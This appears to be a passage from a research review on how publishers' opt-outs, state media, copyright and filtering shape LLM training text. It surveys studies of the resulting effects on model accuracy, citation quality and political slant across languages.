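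The existing corpora did not shrink, since they contain text from earlier crawls. To see whether newer text differs, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from sites whose audience leaned heavily towards one American party rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They do not claim that opt-outs caused either change, but the timing is consistent with that explanation. In September 2022, sites with partisan audiences and sites with balanced audiences barred CCBot at about the same low rate. By 2025, the sites with balanced audiences barred it far more often.

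A quality filter would not have revealed the problem. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier on samples of FineWeb and found that the share of text it rated educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

### State media in the remaining text

The clearest sign of uneven withdrawal comes from state media. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of state outlets. The resulting collection, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries. Their definition of state media includes both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

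Controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in English crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It first jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent pages held steady. The second jump began in 2024, as independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out. The controlled share was about 70% in late 2023, about 80% for most of 2024 and 93% by mid-2025.

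That explanation is plausible, and the timing roughly matches the rise in bans on CCBot. But Li and colleagues inferred it from page counts rather than from each outlet's robots.txt, and they acknowledge that changes in what Common Crawl visits may also matter. They also applied 2025 labels to every year, which moved Voice of America into the controlled group. This affects the level more than the trend. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

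State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these totals by each group's share shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The 93% therefore mostly reflects the near disappearance of independent public broadcasters. It is not a share of all news, because Li and colleagues did not count private newspapers.

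In some smaller languages, state media make up much more of the available text. They supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. Outlets labeled "controlled" account for 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, and the remaining outlets have no label. The label also covers Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster that has published in Uyghur, so a "controlled" outlet is not necessarily controlled by China. Independent broadcasters can also supply a large share, as they do for Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%). If those broadcasters opted out, developers would lose some of the little text that exists in either language.

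Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves state media. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and asked about each in English and in the claimants' languages. The model had to choose which country the territory belonged to. Four models, all now old, answered without retrieval, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media articles. For the state media articles, one version of the software searched only the outlets of the country whose language the question was in, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. Another version searched the outlets of all the claimants.

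To measure bias, they compared answers in the language of the country that controls the territory with answers in the other claimants' languages:

Δ = (*C* − *N*) / *N*

where *C* is how often answers in the controlling country's language agree with Wikipedia and *N* is the average for the other languages. If these were 80% and 40%, Δ would be 100%.

For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, Δ exceeded 100% when the software retrieved only one country's English-language state media. Articles in the country's own language had less effect on average. Li and colleagues suggest that text written for foreigners may be more polarising, or that models may adopt slanted views more readily in English. Searching all the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent across languages and less biased for every model.

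The experiment judged accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia. Unsurprisingly, retrieving Wikipedia made English answers agree with it more often in seven of eight settings. Retrieving state media reduced agreement in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two, and searching all the claimants' outlets gave the lowest agreement. The state-media settings supplied no other sources, so they best represent languages in which little else is available. The experiment does not measure the effect of training on the same articles.

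### Copyright risk and free text

Years before publishers began barring AI crawlers, Levendowski (2018) argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* that American copyright law pushes developers towards biased text. Training involves copying, and damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work (Authors Alliance, *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI*, 2018). Developers who cannot take that risk choose what Levendowski calls "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to get and unlikely to bring a lawsuit, even when it is plainly unrepresentative.

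Her best-known example is a set of 1.6 million emails by employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after a fraud. Researchers have trained many systems on the emails because they are freely available and their writers are unlikely to sue. Books in the public domain carry even less legal risk, but in 2018 most of them dated from before 1923, when publishers printed few books by women or black authors. Wikipedia is free to reuse, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women.

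Large companies can get around the problem by building a service whose users supply text, as Facebook did, or by buying access to other people's text, as IBM did. Levendowski argues that a newcomer could hardly do either, so copyright protects the companies that already dominate. She proposes treating training as fair use. *Fair Learning*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, makes a similar case, arguing that broad access to training data would make AI "better, safer, and fairer".

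Fast Forward Labs' *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017) found the legal analysis persuasive but the benefits overstated, because there is no reason to think recent textbooks are less biased than Wikipedia. That objection is fair and also applies to newspapers. Access to more copyrighted text gives developers more options but does not guarantee that they will select a balanced corpus.

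The largest developers trained on copyrighted news without waiting for permission, so fear of lawsuits restrained them less than Levendowski expected. Opt-outs now create a similar bias towards free text. Fair use can only partly correct it, because a ruling that excuses a developer for copying an article does not oblige the newspaper to let the crawler in or remove its paywall.

Paid licences can make up for some of the loss. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* all allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. In the invented example, a licence that restored half of the 480 missing reputable pages would raise the accurate share from 82% to 86%. The developer would still lack pages from any reputable site that nobody had offered a deal, such as the family-owned newspaper with the good chemistry reporter.

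### Open and small developers

A developer that cannot pay for licensed text must either use older copies of web pages or train on less text. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from the same pages. An open project can still train on those copies, but they lack recent reporting, and the publishers have since asked crawlers to stay away. The Apertus team applied opt-outs to its older text as well. Measuring how much this reduces accuracy would require comparing matched models.

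Even a small team can use a blocklist to remove 710 misinformation sites, but it cannot add back the reporting that reputable publishers have withdrawn. The loss probably matters little for a model that solves equations, and much more for one that answers questions about current events.

Better signals could help if publishers object mainly to commercial use. Longpre and colleagues suggest a standard that would let sites allow crawling only for search engines, for non-commercial AI, or for AI that credits its sources. Publishers could also give open projects cheap licences, but a project that publishes its corpus would give the articles to everyone, including companies that might otherwise have paid for them.

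## Truthfulness: what selected text adds to accuracy

Accuracy covers several abilities, and a model can improve at one without improving at the others. It can recall a fact, such as which reservoir supplies a town's contaminated water. It can avoid repeating a common falsehood, such as that boiling water removes lead. It can also report a source correctly, by giving the lead level that a newspaper printed and linking to the right article. A model trained on thousands of chemistry pages may still repeat the boiling myth if enough other pages do, and a model that avoids the myth may still attribute the newspaper's figure to the water company.

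Researchers usually test knowledge with exam questions, such as those in MMLU, and resistance with questions likely to elicit a popular mistake. Most experiments on training text measure knowledge. There is much less evidence on resistance, and the evidence on reporting comes mainly from audits of finished products that use retrieval.

### Training without the sites that opted out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of what models lose when developers honor opt-outs, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* Like the Apertus team, they applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older text. They used FineWeb-Edu, and the opt-outs removed 8% of its tokens. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 100 billion training tokens. For a third model, they also excluded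 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those had opted out, which removed roughly another 4% of the tokens.

Across ten general benchmarks, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, the one trained without the opted-out sites 42.8%, and the one trained without the news publishers 42.6%. These differences are noise, since scores on single benchmarks moved by up to five points in both directions.

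The model trained without the opted-out sites did noticeably worse on two types of question in Pinocchio, a more detailed test that sorts factual questions by type. One type draws on facts from tables, lists and databases. The other uses statements deliberately altered to fool a language model. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tables were mostly in scientific and medical pages, and that newspaper articles help a model to spot altered facts. Both explanations are plausible guesses. Removing all the news publishers made no difference on political claims or on facts that change over time, where news ought to matter most.

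Newspapers may contribute more than tests on a model this small can reveal. Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on everything got 28.9% right and the one trained without the opted-out sites got 27.5%. Guessing would give 25%. The 1.4-point gap is within the margin of error for 1,000 questions, and both models scored so close to chance that there was little accuracy to lose. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7% of the same questions correctly without being given the articles. Removing news from the training data of a model that size could have a much bigger effect, but nobody has published that experiment.

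### Why copies soften the loss

The corpus also still contained text from the missing newspapers. Fan and colleagues searched for runs of 50 tokens that matched articles on the *Times*'s website. The share of documents containing such runs fell by about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%, when the *Times* and the other opted-out sites were removed. A personal blog had reprinted a whole *Times* article about a quantum computing laboratory, and a British entertainment site had quoted a long passage from an opinion piece. Medical Xpress, a health news site that bars crawlers, had itself republished reports from the Associated Press and Stanford University that other sites also carried.

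Suppose *n* websites carry a fact and each of them withdraws with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that the fact disappears from the corpus is

P(lost) = *q*ⁿ

If half of all sites withdraw independently, a fact on only one site has a 50% chance of disappearing, and a fact on five sites has a 3% chance. The real risk for the second fact is higher because newspapers in the same chain tend to share a policy. Still, the calculation explains why benchmark scores barely change, since benchmarks mostly test facts that many sites have covered. A benchmark is unlikely to include the contaminated tap water, which only one newspaper reported.

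Republished text is also a poor substitute in some ways. A blog may copy the first version of a story and never add the correction. If a corpus contains a newspaper's findings only in copies published elsewhere, the developer can no longer tell where the findings came from, which makes it harder to weight the text by source.

### The gap in medicine

Fan and colleagues then tested whether adding opted-out text late in training helps. They took models trained only on permitted text and continued training them for a short final phase, either on more permitted text or on a mixture that included opted-out pages about news, medicine, or mathematics and science.

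Only the medical pages had a consistent effect. In the longer run, which totaled 1.7 trillion tokens, adding them raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions from biomedical research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a mixed set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the PubMedQA score did not improve (57.4% without the medical pages and 57.0% with them).

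These gains are modest, and some of the difference between subjects may come from quantity. The medical pages came from nine sites, including WebMD and BioMed Central, and held about 10 billion tokens, while the ten news sites supplied about 1 billion. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a page of medical text is worth more than a page of news. Still, a developer has good reason to license medical text first, because a few publishers hold much of the specialist text and a wrong answer can hurt someone.

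### Newspapers, non-fiction and fiction in Norwegian

Norway has run the most thorough test of publishers' text in a smaller language. After rights holders complained about unpaid use of their work, the government asked the National Library to find out how much that work contributed to a language model's performance. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the result. The library holds almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, and the rights holders agreed to the research.

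The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a base corpus of 40 billion words that excluded the publishers' restricted books and newspapers. They then trained copies of that model further on different parts of the restricted material, each for the same number of steps. They scored every model on nine skills and added up the scores. The table shows the change in the total and in three of the skills.

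| Text added | Change in total | Norwegian language | World knowledge | Fairness and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 38.3 | 41.1 | 53.5 |
| Newspapers | +6.37% | 58.2 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% | 52.5 | 41.1 | 56.5 |
| Fiction books | −1.40% | 41.2 | 39.7 | 48.0 |

Newspapers come out well ahead in the total, but nearly all of their gain is in language. They raised the scores for grammar and usage by half and for translation by a quarter, while the total for the other seven skills fell by 1.4%. Knowledge of the world hardly changed, and the score for fairness and truthfulness dropped by more than five points. Non-fiction raised that score by three points.

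The fall in this score may not mean that newspapers make a model less truthful, because the score combines a test for bias against groups of people with a Norwegian version of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Either part could have caused the fall. The comparison with the base model is also slightly unfair, because the base model did not get the extra training steps. Comparing newspapers with books avoids that problem, and there non-fiction does better on truthfulness while newspapers do better on language.

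The benefit of publishers' text also shrank when a model had already learned from a lot of other text. A model trained from random weights on the whole collection, including restricted material, scored 6.7% higher than the base model. When training started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, the advantage was 0.6%. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that additional text may matter less once a model has learned from enough of it, whatever its quality or licence. They also suggest that Mistral's developers, who have not published their training data, may already have used similar copyrighted material. If so, the experiment underestimates what publishers contribute.

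### A corpus with almost no news

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model can do when trained only on text that needs no publisher's permission. They gathered eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, program code and Wikipedia. They then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

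The smaller Comma run averaged 54.7% on 11 benchmarks. Llama, a Meta model of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, averaged 53.4%. The larger run averaged 57.4%, compared with 55.8% for Llama 2 and 58.8% for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two of the 11 benchmarks test programming, where Comma is especially strong. On the other nine, the smaller Comma averaged 58.9% and Llama 59.9%, so openly licensed text was about a point worse on average outside programming.

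Comma scored higher than Llama on MMLU, a test of exam knowledge (42.4% against 34.8%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (62.6% against 76.2%). Kandpal and colleagues point out that success on HellaSwag depends on text such as personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sport, and their corpus has little of either.

Models from different teams differ in more than their training text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the text's effect. A smaller experiment by Kandpal and colleagues changed only the text. Models with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 40.8% after training on openly licensed text and 43.7% after training on FineWeb. Their scores on MMLU were almost equal.

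News makes up only 0.038% of Comma's training mixture. It comes from the few outlets that publish under an open licence, which range from Meduza, an exiled Russian newspaper, to Iran's Tasnim News Agency. Comma can match Llama on exams despite having so little news, which confirms that these exams hardly test what newspapers supply. Kandpal and colleagues report no truthfulness benchmark, so their results provide little evidence about resistance to falsehood. TruthfulQA would have been contaminated anyway, since its questions are among the task datasets that they put into the corpus.

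### The case for not filtering at all

Quality filters discard most of the web, and a recent experiment suggests that very large models might do better without them. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's 240-trillion-token pool of Common Crawl text. They used these samples to train models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the text many times if that still helped. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept half of the tokens, and the full DCLM recipe kept 2.1%.

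The raw text gave the worst model when computing power was limited, but the best when there was enough of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw text than on any of the filtered versions, while the 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on most of them. Large models improved even when Mohri and colleagues added pages whose words they had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a model with enough capacity can learn from that without getting worse at predicting normal word order.

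The larger the sample, the more computing it took before raw text outperformed filtered text. A model with a billion parameters had to train on the 670-million-token sample about once, and on the 10-billion-token sample about ten times. Extending this trend to the whole pool, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw Common Crawl would overtake one filtered version, RefinedWeb, at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times more than the largest training runs so far, which they put at about 5 × 10²⁶, so filtering still helps models trained today. The estimate extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion and does not cover stricter filters such as DCLM's.

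The larger problem for the question of accuracy is how the experiment defines "better". Its main measure is prediction loss,

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token *x*ᵢ that actually came next in a text of *N* tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. If the text states that boiling removes lead, a model lowers its loss by expecting that statement. The researchers measured loss on three collections of fairly clean text, and three simple question sets showed roughly the same trend with more noise, but none of this tests whether a model rejects a popular mistake.

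Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false statements in good prose are an exception. Random strings do little harm because a large model can tell them apart from normal writing, but it has no such clue that a well-written statement is false. A model that meets "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. Their appendix gives a condition for when filtering helps, and the arithmetic is the same as for uneven withdrawal. If a filter keeps a fraction *t* of the right texts on a question and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, it multiplies the odds of right to wrong text by *t*/*f*.

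If 70% of the pages about boiling and lead are right, and a filter keeps 40% of those and 10% of the wrong ones, the share of right pages rises to 90%. If the filter keeps the same fraction of both, the share stays at 70%, however much text it removes. The GPT-3 filter is probably close to this second case, since it gave trusted and distrusted news outlets nearly the same scores. Uneven opt-outs lower the share, because they leave a larger fraction of the wrong pages (*f*) than of the right ones (*t*).

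Whether raw web text is safe therefore depends on how much of it is already right. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. They found on average 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones in astronomy, and 2.80 and 0.23 in medical genetics. These results are reassuring for textbook questions, where few people have a motive to publish the wrong answer, but they are little guide to topics where many people do, such as vaccines, elections or a water company's liability.

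### Learning whom to believe

A developer could leave unreliable text in the corpus and let the model learn to discount it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that models can learn to do something like this without a special training method.

They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions stated who an alias stood for, and questions and answers gave facts about the person behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which worked like the name of a source. Definitions with one string always matched the facts in the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

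In the next stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. When the researchers then asked it about the new people, it used definitions from the previously reliable source more often than those from the unreliable one. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. The researchers do not fully know why it happens.

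When the reliable source was right 95% of the time instead of always, the model learned that source's false definitions more readily than the unreliable source's true ones. The source label outweighed the evidence about the particular claim. This matters a great deal for news, where readers make the same mistake when they believe a false report because a respected newspaper published it.

The experiment used toy data and counted text as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a conspiracy theory could pass that test if enough pages repeat it. Websites that merely copy one another could pass it too.

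Real web pages already carry a label, their address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They omitted the names for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%.

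The TruthfulQA gain is encouraging but weak evidence that the model had learned which sources to trust. It comes from a single training run, and two ordinary methods, stricter filtering and more text, each brought the score to 37.8%. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random code, the average over the ten benchmarks was just as high, so the model evidently needed only labels showing which pages came from the same site, not recognisable names such as Wikipedia. The model might use this grouping to infer which sites are useful, or the grouping might make the text easier to learn. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

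Labels also gave users some control afterwards. The model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when the question was preceded by the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. It scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. The model had therefore linked sources to different standards of answer, and it applied the higher standard only when prompted.

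Judging sources that appear in the input is a separate skill, and models were poor at it when tested in 2025. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models documents of varying trustworthiness and checked whether they ignored the untrustworthy ones. No model did so consistently, and even the best commercial one relied on bad material up to 70% of the time in some tasks. Models that reasoned step by step did better, but larger models did not always beat smaller ones. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these failure rates are probably out of date.

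### Labels or exclusion

Labelling has an advantage over exclusion. A model trained without the boiling myth may not recognise it when a user brings it up. If the training data includes the myth labelled with the name of an unreliable website, the model could in principle learn both the claim and its poor standing. Labels also avoid a hard cut-off. A newspaper that is excellent on football and weak on chemistry can stay in the corpus, and curators need not exclude exiled Russian newspapers along with the state broadcasters that cover the same war.

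The experiments do not yet show that labels can replace filtering, because all three corpora that Gao and colleagues used had already been filtered. Labelling by domain name also shares a weakness with NewsGuard's ratings, since every article on a site gets the same label, and a newspaper's story gets a different label when a blog reprints it. A proper test would train three models from a pool that includes known misinformation sites: one without those sites, one with them unlabelled, and one with them labelled. It would then compare how often each model repeats the sites' false claims. Until someone runs this test, labelling looks like an easy addition to filtering, and excluding sites that mostly publish fabrications remains the safer choice.

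Neither method restores text that publishers have withdrawn, and for recent events a developer has to rely on retrieval.

### Reporting sources correctly

Retrieval gives the model a reliable article, but the model still has to use it properly. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested how well eight AI search tools do this. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool a passage from each one, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. Although all the passages were easy to find with an ordinary Google search, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly and seldom expressed uncertainty. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

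Licences made no consistent difference. *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified best, though neither company's tools got every passage right. Hearst also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT recognised only one of ten passages from Hearst's *San Francisco Chronicle*. Perplexity's paid version identified nearly a third of the 90 passages from articles that their publishers had barred it from crawling, possibly through copies on other sites. Ten passages per publisher are too few to measure the effect of a contract, but the errors show that a contract does not guarantee a correct citation.

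Most people ask assistants about the news rather than for the source of a passage. The BBC tested four assistants, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, on 100 questions about the news and published the results in February 2025. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC articles, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to those articles were altered or did not appear in them.

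In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger follow-up, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked around 3,000 answers from the same four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Missing, misleading or wrong attributions were the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

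Broadcasters have a stake in the results of these audits, and they did not measure how often human journalists make similar mistakes when summarising another outlet's story. The assistants have also changed a lot since 2025. But the BBC's finding about its own articles shows that an answer can be less reliable than its source. Suppose a newspaper's claims are true 98% of the time and an assistant reports them correctly 80% of the time, with every misreported claim false. The user then gets a true claim in 78% of cases. Switching to a newspaper that is right 99.5% of the time raises this to 80%, while getting the assistant to report the first newspaper correctly 95% of the time raises it to 93%.

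## Viewpoint: how slant in the text becomes slant in the answers

An assistant can get every fact right and still favour one side. Suppose someone asks why a town's tap water contains lead. One answer might start with the water company's failure to replace old pipes, and another with the regulator's refusal to let the company raise prices to pay for new ones. Both may be true, so a test of accuracy would not distinguish them.

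These two answers differ in framing. They would differ in stance if one argued that the company should compensate residents and the other argued against it. A model can also slant an answer through its choice of topic, for instance by listing the town's main problems without mentioning the water.

### Measuring stance, framing and topic

Many researchers measure stance by giving a model a political questionnaire, often the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis and a social axis. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) points out that the test is not a scientifically valid survey. The study collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that the test exaggerated the bias of some, such as GPT-3.5. Measured bias often changed with the prompt, although models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left.

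Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which they revised in 2026, reduced the problem of wording by asking each question thousands of times. They took 239 statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries, including one that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six versions, one of them negated and one with the opposite meaning, and combined these with 12 sets of instructions. The model answered every combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. Its stance on a policy is then

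stance = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

where *n* is the number of statements about the policy and *r*ⱼ is the model's response to statement *j*, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement. The factor *a*ⱼ is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model takes the same side nearly every time. A score near 0 is harder to read, because a model that contradicts itself gets the same score as one that has no preference.

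David Rozado objects to questionnaires altogether. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, he argues that people rarely make a model choose from fixed answers, and that slant is more likely to appear in long, open-ended text. Other researchers have looked for measures closer to real politics. Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compared the votes models predicted with those parliaments recorded. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models' sentiment was more positive towards left-libertarian politicians than towards right-authoritarian ones. The pattern varied by language. Llama 3 8B, for example, had no significant bias against far-right politicians in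 Arabic.

Researchers can also show a judge two answers and ask which is more favourable to some person or government. The result is a win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks one kind of answer as more favourable. A win rate gives the direction of a difference but not its size. If every answer about a government became slightly more favourable, a careful judge could report a win rate of 100%. A more favourable answer is not necessarily worse, since some governments deserve praise for some things.

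Framing is harder to measure. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports by centrist news outlets. They used software to score how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Gemini's summaries were slightly closer to the right's coverage than GPT's, but the gap was only 0.005 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Such a score mostly reflects shared subject matter and vocabulary, so it could easily miss the slant in a neutrally worded summary that omits the fact most damaging to the water company. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, studied 10,850 articles generated by seven models, which is closer to real writing, but someone still has to decide what a fair article would have contained.

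Software can measure choice of topic by sorting documents or answers into clusters and counting how many fall in each. But there is no agreed figure for how much of a model's output should be about gun laws or affordable housing.

### Why one language can have its own slant

If a question is in Chinese, the most relevant patterns a model has learned come largely from Chinese text. Models carry knowledge from one language to another imperfectly, though better between languages that share written characters or word parts.

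Suppose a corpus has 100,000 English pages and 1,000 Chinese pages about a Chinese leader, and 200 of the Chinese pages repeat the same government script. The script appears on about 0.2% of all the pages but 20% of the Chinese ones, so an answer in Chinese could echo it even if an answer in English hardly reflects it. Repetition strengthens the effect, because models are more likely to memorise phrases that recur in their training data. Deduplication may not help, since it can easily keep a page that mixes three scripted paragraphs with other material.

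### Chinese state text, from corpus to model

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this process in six studies, the first five of which concern China.

In the first study, they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They compared it with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A web page counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of these articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

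The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the term. Pages about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Matched documents outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1.

Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of state outlets would have missed most of them. This is a serious weakness of any filter that rates whole websites. However, most of the matched pages shared only some passages with a state article, and a page that quoted a script at length to criticise it could also count as a match.

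The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it completed the phrase, allowing for small differences. The GPT and Claude models they tested completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and no larger a share of the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the state phrases were somewhere in the models' training data, but it does not show that they affected the views in the models' answers.

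The third study addressed that question with an experiment. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on news that the state controlled but had not scripted, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by subject, year and length. After the same post-training in English, each version answered 144 questions about Chinese politics, and the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the original model's.

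After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. All three kinds of text raised the rate, but scripted news raised it most. Because the unscripted articles covered similar events, subject matter alone does not explain the gap.

Some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it was, while the version trained on the same number of scripted articles called China a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

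This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text and measured the result, so it is the best evidence of cause and effect. It probably exaggerates the size of the effect in commercial models. Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to outweigh the articles, and the articles came near the end of training, when new text tends to influence a model more. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for general readers, gives the same warning about recently added documents. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but they could not train many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text, as they would have liked.

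### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues tested commercial models, whose training text outsiders can't change. If Chinese state media influence these models, the models' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants comparing them could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

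They then used language models as judges for a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. On China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear difference for Britain or the United States.

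The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. All of these questions mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party. In a separate sample of political requests in Chinese, half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% asked for information or opinions. The slant could therefore spread through essays as well as answers.

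For the sixth study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. They asked four models roughly 134 political questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to the country's leaders and institutions than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages or were slightly more critical in the local language.

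This last result is a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, and their web text might favour the government for reasons other than state scripts, such as critics being in prison or writing in another language. The researchers ruled out one simple explanation, that models are more positive about everything in certain languages, by asking the same kinds of question about the United States and China and finding no such pattern.

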